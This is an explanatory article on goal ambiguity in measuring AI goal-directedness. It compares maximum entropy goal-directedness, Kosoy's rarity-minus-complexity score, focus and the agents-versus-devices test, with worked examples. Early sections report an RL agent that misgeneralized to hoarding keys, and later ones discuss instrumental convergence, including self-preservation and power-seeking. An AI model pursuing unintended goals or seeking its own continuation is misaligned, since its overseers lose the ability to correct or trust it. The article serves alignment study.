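# Goal ambiguity: reading a goal-directedness score when many reward functions fit the same policy

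## Policies, rewards and scores of goal-directedness

Goal ambiguity occurs when several distinct goals fit an agent's behaviour about equally well. It is a persistent problem in measuring goal-directedness, which is roughly how well one can describe a system's behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. Behaviour can look clearly purposeful without revealing which goal it serves. Philosophers and economists have long inferred what people want from what they do. AI researchers now do the same with trained systems, partly to find out whether a system has learned a goal that nobody intended.

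Suppose an observer watches an agent walk through a building full of locked rooms. The agent picks up every key it passes but has not yet opened a door. The observer can be fairly sure that the agent is not wandering at random, but it could want to get into the archive or the kitchen, or it could just like keys. Every locked room adds another possible explanation, and the more doors a key opens, the less the observer can infer about the agent's goal from seeing it pick up that key.

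In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) to train an agent in mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that chased keys and ran into chests along the way did very well. An agent trying to open chests and one trying to collect keys would therefore have behaved in much the same way during training. When the researchers tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory, in a corner of the screen. Langosco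 and colleagues describe the agent as having learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, but they grant that other objectives might explain what their agents did.

A language model showed a weaker version of the same result. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate small grids, described in text, to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. This isn't evidence that it values keys, since any agent trying to reach the goal would fetch the key. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A weak attraction to keys could explain this, but so could a habit learned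 from text about games, in which keys usually matter.

### Policies, rewards and regret

Stating the question precisely requires a model of the agent's situation, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on anything earlier. MDPs normally include a reward function, but starting without one makes it possible to vary the goal while holding the world fixed.

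A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. It covers states that the agent never reaches, so watching a single run shows only part of it.

A reward function assigns numbers to states or to transitions between them, while a utility function assigns numbers to whole outcomes. For example, a reward function might give one point for every chest opened, and a utility function might give 1 for ending up in the archive and 0 for ending up anywhere else. Either can represent a candidate goal, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "goal" as another word for a reward function. A goal in this sense specifies how much each result counts and leaves out whatever goes on inside the agent.

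Given a reward function R, a policy π has an expected return, written V_R(π): the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. A policy is optimal for R if no other policy has a higher expected return. Its regret is the shortfall:

regret of π under R = (highest expected return any policy achieves under R) − V_R(π)

A policy is near-optimal for R if its regret is below a stated tolerance. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that the tolerance is needed because training has finite resources and seldom finds the exact optimum. But multiplying every reward by ten makes every regret ten times larger while leaving the same policies optimal, so a tolerance of 0.1 can't be interpreted until the scale is fixed. A common solution is to keep all utilities between 0 and 1.

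A policy has a separate regret for each reward function, and several of these regrets can be zero at once. If a reward function gives the same number to everything, every policy is optimal for it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) illustrate this in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* with a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. Since no route leads to cheese, every route is equally good, and aimless wandering looks just like the pursuit of cheese. Being optimal for a goal is therefore weak evidence of having it. Judging whether a policy has a goal also requires considering how many other policies would have done as well and how many other goals the same policy would have served.

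### Ends and means

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it values as a means to something else. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them but care about her health. An assistant trying to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second, but it observes the same choice in both.

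In an MDP, the difference between ends and means corresponds to the difference between reward and value. The reward of a state is what the agent gets for being there, while its value reflects the reward the agent can expect from there onwards. Holding a key, for example, may bring no reward but have a high value. Sensible agents choose by value, so their behaviour makes means hard to tell from ends. A common method of learning rewards from human choices assumes that people compare options by the reward collected along the way, but people may also weigh where each option leaves them. Marklund and colleagues analyse a case where people do this when comparing single steps from the same state. They show that the method then learns the value function (up to a constant) in place of the reward, so every useful means appears to be an end.

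Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposes the instrumental convergence thesis, that certain instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Staying in existence is the standard example, since an agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action convergently instrumental if it helps to achieve a range of objectives, and proves theorems about when most reward functions favour keeping options open.

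*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) splits the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" says that certain things would help with many goals, and "Goal Pursuit" says that many agents would actually go after those things. The first claim does not establish the second, because an agent with several goals may not pursue something just because it would help with many of them individually. Thorstad grants that money would serve many of his own goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

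Bostrom offers the thesis as a way to predict some of an agent's intermediate goals, which may be possible even for an observer who knows almost nothing about its final ones. It also makes it harder to infer a measured policy's goal. If agents with nearly any goal would gather resources, then seeing an agent gather resources rules out hardly any goals.

### When it makes sense to ascribe a goal

Much of the work on measuring goal-directedness draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of what justifies saying that a system has a goal. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes several strategies for predicting what a thing will do. One uses its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Another relies on its design, as when people predict that an alarm clock will ring at the hour it shows. A third, the intentional stance, treats the thing as a rational agent. The predictor works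 out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A player who expects a chess computer to decline a knight offered as a trap is using this third strategy, and usually has no other practical method.

On Dennett's view, a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts much of its behaviour, and no further fact is needed. An obvious objection is that everything would then count as having beliefs and desires. Dennett notes that even a lectern behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. He replies that this description adds no predictive power, since everyone already knew the lectern would do nothing. Taking the stance is optional, but how well it works is an objective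 matter.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives examples of when it helps to explain a system by its goals. Newton's laws explain the parabolic path of a falling stone, but saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The mechanical description of the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour.

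Dennett's thermostat also shows why predictive success may not single out one goal. The same device, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its internal states hardly determine what it is "about". As a designer adds senses and ways of acting, fewer interpretations fit, until in practice only one is left. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person might be "about equally good" and better than all others, but he thinks this possibility is negligible in practice. It seems less negligible for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, for which an observer can start from safe guesses about goals, such as food or escape from danger. With a language model, the observer is often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two can yield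 the same predictions.

The intentional stance therefore leaves us with the separate questions of how far a system is directed at some goal and which goal that is. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is used to identify which goal a system is optimising. The paper's own score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), addresses how far the system is goal-directed by measuring how much better a goal predicts a policy's actions than uniform random choice does. Orseau and colleagues likewise compute the probability that a system is an agent by adding up the evidence over many possible goals. Both questions can be answered together for AlphaGo, whereas the key collector comes out as strongly directed while its goal remains unknown.

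Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively and that a score reflects only the fit between a system and somebody's formal model of it. They point out that the same behavior can be described as pursuing different goals. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a margin. Each finer description is a somewhat different goal, and nobody has a general way of telling which one a system is directed at. These examples seem to support a narrower conclusion. They mainly show that it is hard to tell which goal a system has, and a mouse that runs to the cheese every time is far from random under any of the descriptions. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score depends on which goals the measurer chose to try.

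### The five-room example

A very small world can show the problem with exact numbers. An agent makes three moves, each either Left or Right. If its first move is Left, it enters room 5 and stays there whatever its second and third moves are. If its first move is Right, it enters a hallway. Its second move then takes it towards either rooms 1 and 2 or rooms 3 and 4, and its third takes it into one room of that pair.

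| First move | Second move | Third move | Final room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | either | either | 5 |
| Right | Left | Left | 1 |
| Right | Left | Right | 2 |
| Right | Right | Left | 3 |
| Right | Right | Right | 4 |

Of the 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of actions, four end in room 5 and one ends in each of the other rooms. An agent that chose each move by tossing a fair coin would finish in room 5 half the time and in each other room one time in eight.

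Utility depends only on the final room. The route and the hallway earn nothing, so a goal in this world is a list of five numbers between 0 and 1, one for each room. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) studies instrumental convergence in worlds of this form, finite decision trees in which the agent cares only about where it ends up.

An agent that wants to reach room 1 must go Right on its first move, since no path leads there from room 5. The same is true if it wants room 2, 3 or 4, or would be equally satisfied with any of the four. Right is also the best move for an agent that likes room 5 but likes room 3 a little more. In general, Right is an optimal first move whenever some room from 1 to 4 is at least as good as room 5, while Left is optimal only when room 5 is at least as good as every other room. An observer therefore learns a good deal about the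 agent's possible goals from seeing it go Left, but seeing it go Right shows only that, if it is choosing well, room 5 is not its sole favourite.

Several reward functions can fit a policy even when we observe its whole run. Suppose a policy always goes Right, Left, Right and ends in room 2. It has zero regret if room 2 is worth 1 and the other rooms 0, and also if rooms 1 to 4 are each worth 1 and room 5 is worth 0. If rooms 1 to 5 are worth 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0, its regret is 0.05, so it is near-optimal at a tolerance of 0.1 even though room 1 has the highest reward.

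Another policy goes Right and then tosses a fair coin at each of the two remaining moves, so it ends in each of rooms 1 to 4 a quarter of the time. For a person who wants only room 2, it earns 0.25 where the best policy earns 1, a regret of 0.75. For a person content with any room but the fifth, its regret is zero. Under the list that runs from 1 down to 0, it earns 0.95 on average and has a regret of 0.05, the same figures as the policy that always ends in room 2.

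## Scores that look for the one best-fitting goal

A policy can have zero regret under a goal because the goal is easy to satisfy. MEG, which MacDermott and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2024, accounts for this by giving a policy a high score for a goal only if knowing the goal makes the policy's actions much easier to predict. When almost anything an agent might do would satisfy the goal, knowing the goal does very little to help predict the agent's actions, so the score stays low even for a policy that never fails.

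This works well for measuring how strongly a policy pursues a goal chosen in advance. If no goal has been chosen, a researcher can try many and keep the highest score. Several goals may tie for that score, which leaves the policy's goal ambiguous.

### What a goal predicts

Agents with the same goal can differ in how well they achieve it. A beginner and a grandmaster both want to win at chess, but they play very differently. MacDermott and colleagues therefore make a separate prediction for each level of competence. For every expected utility that some policy could achieve, they find the policy that achieves exactly that much and is otherwise as random as possible. They measure randomness by entropy, which is how unpredictable a choice is and is greatest when every action is equally likely. Following Occam's razor, they assume that the agent does this well at this goal and assume as little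 else as possible.

The MEG of a policy π for a utility function U is how much better the best of these predictions does than uniform random choice:

MEG_U(π) = max over predictions m of E_π [ sum over moves of ( log m(a) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here a is the action the policy takes, m(a) is its predicted probability, n is the number of available actions, and E_π is the average over the policy's runs. With base-2 logarithms, the result is in bits. A gain of 1 bit means that the predicted probability of the policy's actions is twice what it would be under random choice, and a gain of 3 bits means it is eight times as high.

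In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction for a cheese-seeking mouse of this competence also gives an 80% probability of going towards the cheese. That prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 in natural logarithms, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19, or about 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, or 1 bit, which is the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

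### Fitting the rationality parameter

In an MDP, all these predictions give each action a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is roughly the utility that the agent can expect after taking the action and β is a "rationality parameter". At β = 0 the choice is uniformly random. As β rises, better actions become more likely, and in the limit the agent takes only the best action, choosing evenly if several tie. Q differs from ordinary expected utility in using a smoothed maximum over the agent's later choices instead of a plain one, so a branch with several good continuations counts for slightly more than a branch with only one.

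Computing MEG for a known goal therefore means finding the best β. The algorithm starts from some value of β, works backwards from the last move to get the predicted probabilities, and compares the expected utility of the prediction with that of the policy. It raises β if the policy's expected utility is higher and lowers β if it is lower. The predictive gain has a single peak in β, so the search can't get stuck at a lower one. For an optimal policy, β may grow without limit, but the score still converges to a finite value.

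The search uses only the policy's expected utility, so two policies with the same expected utility under a goal get the same MEG for that goal, however differently they behave.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that the score is never below zero and is at most the sum, over all moves, of the logarithm of the number of actions. For example, three moves with two options each can give at most 3 bits. Longer tasks have higher maximum scores because they offer more chances to see evidence, so raw scores from different tasks are hard to compare. They also prove that a uniformly random policy scores zero for every goal, and that every policy scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

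Adding a constant to the utilities or multiplying them by a constant leaves the MEG score unchanged. Older methods from inverse reinforcement learning lack this property if one simply plugs in a utility function. For a mouse that always reaches the cheese, doubling all the utilities would raise the predicted log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, so the mouse would seem more strongly directed at the doubled utilities than at the original ones. MEG avoids this by refitting β, which halves when the utilities double.

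The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it, since neither result looks like an accident. The paper mentions that one could instead put a minus sign on the score of any policy that does worse than random.

### The five rooms in bits

We can work out MEG by hand in the five-room example. Each move has a fixed result, so the prediction for a goal gives each of the eight sequences of moves a probability proportional to e^(β × utility of the final room). Random choice gives each sequence a probability of 1/8. The scores below are in bits, and "open rooms" means rooms 1 to 4.

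| Goal | First move Right, scored alone | Always Right, Left, Left (room 1) | Right, then two coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 only | 1 | 3 | 0.083 |
| Room 1 or room 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Any open room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded list: 1, 0.95, 0.95, 0.9, 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.97 |

An agent that wants room 1 and chooses well always starts with Right, while a coin toss gives Right a probability of one half. The gain is log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. The calculation is the same for room 2, room 3, room 4 and "any open room", so all of these goals score the full bit available for the first move. Without the minus sign for doing badly, even "room 5 only" scores the full bit, because going Right is the surest way to miss room 5.

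The goals get different scores over the whole path to room 1. "Room 1 only" predicts all three moves and gets 3 bits. "Any open room" predicts the first move but does no better than chance on the other two, so it still gets 1 bit.

The policy that goes Right and then tosses coins ends in room 1 a quarter of the time, twice as often as random choice would. The best prediction for an agent that wants room 1 therefore puts 1/4 on the sequence that leads there and spreads the remaining 3/4 over the other seven. Its gain is

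1/4 × log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/8) + 3/4 × log₂(3/4 ÷ 7/8) = 0.25 − 0.167 = 0.083 bits.

The policy always goes Right first, yet this prediction gives Right a probability of only 57%, because a single β has to cover every move. If β were high enough to make an agent seeking room 1 certain to go Right, that agent would not choose at random later, so the policy's random final moves lower the score of every single-room goal. The goal "any open room" does not have this problem and keeps its full score of one bit.

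The graded list, in which room 1 is best by a small margin, gets the full 3 bits for the path to room 1, because rescaling makes a slight preference count as much as a strong one. For a policy that always goes to room 2, which this list values at 0.95, it gets only 0.97 bits, so a regret of 0.05 lowers the score by two thirds. The coin-tossing policy also earns 0.95 on average under this list, so the list again gets 0.97 bits, almost as much as the 1 bit for "any open room". An observer who began with even odds between the two goals would need about 125 runs, on average, to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "any open room".

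### Taking the maximum over many goals

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues define the score as the highest MEG that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. The class might contain every utility function that depends on certain variables. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three candidates, up to rescaling: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it, and not caring.

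The maximum exists whether or not one goal stands out. After a single move to the right in the five-room example, the maximum is 1 bit, and every goal that values some open room above room 5 reaches it. Removing all but one of those goals, or adding a thousand more that tie with them, would not change the score. After the whole path to room 1, the maximum is 3 bits, which would normally count as strong evidence of a goal. But any list of utilities with room 1 strictly at the top gets 3 bits, whether it puts room 5 a close second or last.

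Observing more of the same behaviour will not distinguish between these lists, because they differ only over rooms the agent never enters. The same problem came up in a comment exchange on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy's research programme. A reader wondered whether a policy could stay optimal if one changed the utility function somewhere far from what the policy does. The reply conceded that a conjecture in the overview was "obviously false" as stated, because one can set the utility to zero after some action the policy never takes and keep everything else the same.

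The algorithm for unknown goals represents the utility function with a neural network and adjusts the network and β together. This search can stop at a local peak, so its result is only a lower bound on the true maximum. MacDermott and colleagues report averages over several random starts. When goals tie, the starting point presumably determines which one the search finds, so treating the final network as "the goal" may be a mistake.

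The score also depends on the class of utility functions considered. If utility may depend directly on the policy's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because "do exactly what this policy does" is one of the available goals. MacDermott and colleagues note that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would therefore not be very informative. Leaving out the variable that the agent cares about has the opposite effect and makes the score misleadingly low. They suggest treating MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score need not mean there is no goal.

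*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how human override affects an agent's incentives, counts this dependence in the measure's favour. Some philosophers worry that ascribing a goal is a matter of interpretation, and the paper replies that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate objectives. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from much the same dependence that the measure isn't objective. The paper's reply seems good enough for a known goal, since anyone can see which goal the score refers to and repeat the calculation. It is weaker for a maximum over candidate goals, because a score of 3 bits doesn't show which goals achieved it. The measurer needs to publish the goals at or near the maximum along with the score.

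### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its action would move it. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering the cliff, and −1 for every other square.

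To vary the difficulty, the researchers extended the goal from one square to two, three or four squares along the top row and the back column. For each version, they computed an optimal policy's score for the actual reward, then searched for the utility function that gave the policy the best score.

| Squares in the goal region | Score for the actual reward | Best score found in the search |
|---|---|---|
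| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward falls by about half as the goal gets easier, although it rises slightly between three squares and four. All four policies are optimal, so differences in competence don't explain the fall. More policies do well when the goal is large, so doing well is weaker evidence that an agent was trying. With one goal square, the search found a lower score than the actual reward gets. The maximum over a set of utility functions that includes the reward can't be lower than the reward's own score, so the search must have missed it.

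The search results hardly change, which the paper explains with maps of where the policies spend their time. Even when four squares count as the goal, the optimal policy still goes to the same few nearby ones. A narrower utility function that rewards only those squares fits the policy just as well, and it gets a higher score because fewer policies would satisfy it.

With four goal squares, the best-fitting goal scores 35.4 and the reward for which the policy is optimal scores 18.9. Similarly, in the five rooms, someone who would be happy with any open room but always takes Left in the hallway out of habit gets 3 bits for wanting room 1 and 1 bit for wanting any open room. Taking the maximum favours narrow goals whenever an agent with a broad goal settles into a routine.

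A second CliffWorld experiment shows a wider gap. It used policies that usually act optimally but choose a random action with some fixed probability. When one action in ten was random, the score for the actual reward was only 2.4, while the search found a utility function with a score of 26.1. When half the actions were random, the figures were 0.20 and 2.9. This is probably because MEG for a known goal depends only on expected utility, which random steps next to a cliff reduce sharply. A mostly careful agent that sometimes slips may therefore get about as much reward as a far less purposeful one. Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes fully random, so the maximum still separates purposeful from aimless behaviour, but it is much less reliable for identifying the purpose.

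### When the best policy is not unique

A policy is sure to get the maximum score for a goal if it is the only optimal policy for that goal. Often several policies are optimal, and an agent that follows one of them may score below the maximum. A measure of evidence should work this way, despite the objection that such an agent has done everything right, because an agent is unlikely to follow a goal's only optimal policy by accident and could more easily do so when there are many.

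In the five-room example, one of the eight move sequences reaches room 1, two reach room 1 or 2, and four reach an open room. An agent that always succeeds scores log₂(8/1) = 3, log₂(8/2) = 2 and log₂(8/4) = 1 bits for these goals. For a goal that all eight sequences satisfy, it scores log₂(8/8) = 0 bits.

This rule can mislead someone trying to identify an agent's goal. An agent whose real goal is broad can never score highly for that goal, however faithfully the agent pursues it, so the right goal can get a low score while a wrong one gets a high score.

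### Kosoy's score: rarity minus complexity

Kosoy's measure starts from the same thought about accidents. *PreDCA*, an online account of a protocol in which an AI would work out who its user is and what the user wants, gives the formula. For an agent G and a utility function U,

g(G|U) = −log₂ Pr[ a random policy does at least as well by U as G's policy does ].

If one random policy in 1,024 would do as well, g is 10 bits. To judge which utility function the agent has, Kosoy also takes into account how complicated each one is. The probability that the agent has utility function U is proportional to

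2^(−K(U)) ÷ Pr[ a random policy does at least as well by U as G's policy does ],

where K(U) is the Kolmogorov complexity of U, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. In logarithms this is g(G|U) − K(U), the rarity of doing so well less the complexity of the goal.

Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, give a more general definition as part of a larger theory of agents that belong to the physical world. They define an agent's intelligence relative to a loss function (the negative of a utility function), a prior over how the world might be, and a baseline distribution for drawing random policies. They suggest choosing a prior and a baseline that both give more weight to simpler possibilities.

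The choice of baseline affects whether a contrived goal can score well. Suppose the baseline treats all sequences of actions as equally likely, and consider the goal "act exactly as this person's brain would". Each further action makes a perfect match rarer, while the goal's description stays about as long as a description of the brain. As a comment on *PreDCA* points out, once the actions outnumber the bits needed to specify the brain, the formula would select this as the person's goal. A baseline that favours simple policies prevents this. If a program of K bits can produce the agent's behaviour, a random draw from that baseline matches the behaviour with a probability of roughly 2^(−K) or more. The contrived goal gains at most about K bits for rarity and loses about K bits for complexity, so its net score is at most about zero.

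A goal such as winning at Go has a short description, but a program that plays perfectly by searching every possible game is also short, though it would take impossibly long to run. If only program length counts, perfect play is no rarer than that short program, and the goal scores hardly better than the contrived one. The measure of complexity must therefore also include computing time. Good play then requires a lot of computation while the goal remains simple to state, so winning at Go can score well above the contrived goal. With that addition, the complexity penalty handles part of what MEG leaves to the choice of variables.

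It can also settle ties, but in the five-room example the result depends on the language used to describe goals. With all eight sequences equally likely, always going to room 1 gets a g of 3 bits for "room 1 only" and 1 bit for "any open room", the same as under MEG. Suppose the language first specifies "an open room" and then needs two more bits to say which of the four. "Room 1 only" then gains two bits in rarity and loses two in complexity, so the goals tie. A language with a shorter word for room 1 would favor "room 1 only", while one with a longer word would favor "any open room". Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most an additive constant, which matters little when goals differ by thousands of bits but here determines which goal scores higher.

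Another comment on *PreDCA* describes a higher-stakes case with two utility functions. One measures human happiness by certain chemical states of the brain. The other measures what people would count as happiness if they were much wiser, and gives no credit for putting brains in vats to make them feel good. An average person's behaviour probably serves both about equally well, so the rarity terms cancel. The formula then scores the chemical version higher because it is simpler to write down, even though most people would reject it as a goal. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so any working version of the score would have to estimate it.

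### Focus: trying without succeeding

Both of these scores depend on how well the agent does. On the forum LessWrong, adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, objected to tying goal-directedness to competence. AlphaGo loses consistently to its stronger successor AlphaZero, but it is still trying to win. The post proposes measuring how hard a system is trying, which it calls focus, in four steps:

1. Take a goal to be a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 everywhere else.
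2. Collect all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including half-trained ones.
3. Choose a measure of distance between policies, such as the number of states in which they act differently.
4. Find the distance from the observed policy to the nearest policy in the collection. The smaller the distance, the greater the focus.

Including half-trained policies lets a poor player count as fully focused on winning, but it also creates a problem, as the post acknowledges. If training may start from any policy and stop immediately, it can start and stop at the observed policy, so every policy is in every collection. adamShimi suggested requiring enough training to update the value of every state at least once. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this would penalise agents for not knowing things they had no chance to learn. For example, someone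 who wants sweet food and tries an unfamiliar fruit that turns out to be bitter would seem less focused on sweetness, because a policy trained on every state would have avoided the fruit. adamShimi accepted the example and later admitted having no good alternative.

Focus isn't meant to pick out a single goal. Unlike probability, it isn't divided among goals, so a policy can have maximal focus on several at once. Every policy has maximal focus on the goal that contains all possible states, so the post proposes weighing focus against the goal's "triviality". A modest focus on a demanding goal would then count for more than a very high focus on a trivial one. The post gives no formula for this weighting.

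In a comment, Joe Collman gave the example of a system devoted to fetching him bananas. Its behaviour also fits the goal "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess", but it seems wrong to call the system maximally focused on that goal. Collman preferred to say that a system's actions are consistent with a certain focus, and suggested testing the goal across many environments and taking the worst result. One of those environments would have no bananas and a chess position in which the system could mate in one move, which it would do if it aimed to win at chess.

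adamShimi liked the idea but doubted that it solved the problem. However many environments one tries, the reply went, focus on a larger set of goal states is always at least as great as focus on a smaller set inside it. Hence the need for a weight that shrinks as the goal grows. The claim holds in the five rooms, where any policy trained to reach room 1 also reaches an open room. It doesn't seem to hold everywhere. In CliffWorld, a policy that makes for a distant goal square is no longer optimal once nearer squares count as well, and a banana-fetcher that ignores an easy checkmate is a poor fit for "bananas or chess". Collman's environments look useful for exactly that reason.

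MEG already includes something like the triviality weight. For the path to room 1, it gives the broad goal fewer bits than the narrow one, based on the share of behaviour that would satisfy each goal rather than a count of states. But it cannot distinguish a system that wants only bananas from one that slightly prefers bananas to chess if both always fetch bananas.

Michele Campolo offered a case in which weighting goals by size can't help. In a long row of states, an agent can either step forward or go back to the start from each state. One agent gets its reward at state k and another at state k + 1. Their policies differ in only one state, where the first agent turns back and the second takes one more step. As the row gets longer, that difference becomes a vanishing share of the whole, and each agent has almost maximal focus on the other's goal. The goals are equally large, so they are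 equally trivial. adamShimi called this a perfect example of two distinct goals with nearly maximal focus, and thought it might be impossible to tell them apart from behaviour.

The near-tie makes the two goals look harder to tell apart than they are, because it comes from a distance that counts all states equally, including the many that neither agent visits. The first agent turns back at state k every time and so never collects the second agent's reward, which anyone watching state k would notice. MEG counts only the moves that the agent makes and would separate the two goals easily. Other ties come from the behaviour itself, as with the lists that differ only over rooms nobody enters.

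*Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* presents a later version of focus that replaces the single number with four. One measures how well the system reaches the goal across a range of environments. Another is the goal's Kolmogorov complexity. When goals are close or equal on the other factors, the post recommends comparing their complexity to judge which is more likely to emerge from training. This would make almost no difference for Campolo's two agents, since "state k" and "state k + 1" take nearly the same number of bits to describe.

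## Scores that add up the evidence over many goals

A best-fit score is the same whether one goal reaches the maximum or a thousand do. Other scores add up how well a system's behaviour fits each goal in a class, then compare the total with how well an explanation without goals fits. Researchers can use these scores without deciding which goal the system has. Behaviour that fits many goals raises the total, so goal ambiguity and high scores often occur together.

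### Agents against devices

The test of Orseau and colleagues compares two kinds of description of a system that takes inputs and produces outputs. A device description is a rule that gives the probability of the next output from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description consists of a utility function and the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for it. Every description of either kind assigns some probability to the run of actions that an observer has seen. The test averages these probabilities within each class, using weights that the measurer chooses in advance:

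M_agent(run) = sum over goals u of (weight of u) × P(run | an agent that wants u)

M_device(run) = sum over devices d of (weight of d) × P(run | d)

If the observer starts with even odds between the classes, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | run) = M_agent(run) ÷ (M_agent(run) + M_device(run)).

The same arithmetic gives a probability for each goal, which is that goal's share of the total.

Real agents make mistakes, so the test includes an error rate ε. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes a best action, choosing evenly if several tie, and otherwise it takes one of the others. The observer doesn't know ε, so the test averages over all values from 0 to 1. Suppose a system with four actions makes ten moves in a row, each of them the only best move for some goal. An agent with that goal would produce this run with probability 1/11, while random moves would produce it with probability of about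 one in a million. If one of the ten moves is a mistake, the probability for the agent drops to 1/330, which is still far higher than for random moves.

### Four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). They moved a triangle around the grid by hand and asked which class described its path better. The four goals, one for each balloon, had equal weight. A device could react only to its last move and the kind of square in front of it, which makes 24 situations. For each situation, the device class learns from the run how often each move follows, so a system that keeps reacting the same way soon becomes easy to predict.

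| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip to the blue balloon gave stronger evidence of agency than the direct trip to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which outweighed the inefficiency of the detour. The long route also gave the observer more moves to judge by. A path that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device.

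The random path shows a limit of comparing only two classes. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have predicted this path better than either class did. "Device" got 92% because it described the path less badly than the other class, so the score doesn't indicate that the triangle was following a rule.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. Agents with a single fixed goal predicted this path much worse than devices did. Orseau and colleagues then allowed agents to change goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t, and the agent class predicted the path far better than the device class. The goal was still ambiguous for much of the run. Between steps 3 and 19, the triangle did not seem to be heading for the magenta balloon, but the test could not yet identify which of the other three was its goal.

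### Choosing the two classes

The result depends on which devices and goals the measurer includes. Orseau and colleagues consider including every computable device and halving its weight for each extra bit in its description. But this class includes programs that can plan towards any goal, so every agent is also a device with a somewhat longer description. The odds in favour of "agent" could then never pass a fixed limit, however long the system went on reaching its goal. Penalising devices for computing time would help, since planning takes a lot of it. But the agent descriptions would not be penalised for the time their own planning takes, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To offset this, Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

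One of the test's inventors has since questioned its basis. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) study systems purely by their outward behaviour, pairing each with an environment and a success condition. They prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when it is the only optimal policy for some combination of environment and success condition. In general, many combinations do this for the same policy. They write that their results call into question whether one can in principle distinguish agents from non-agents as the earlier test does.

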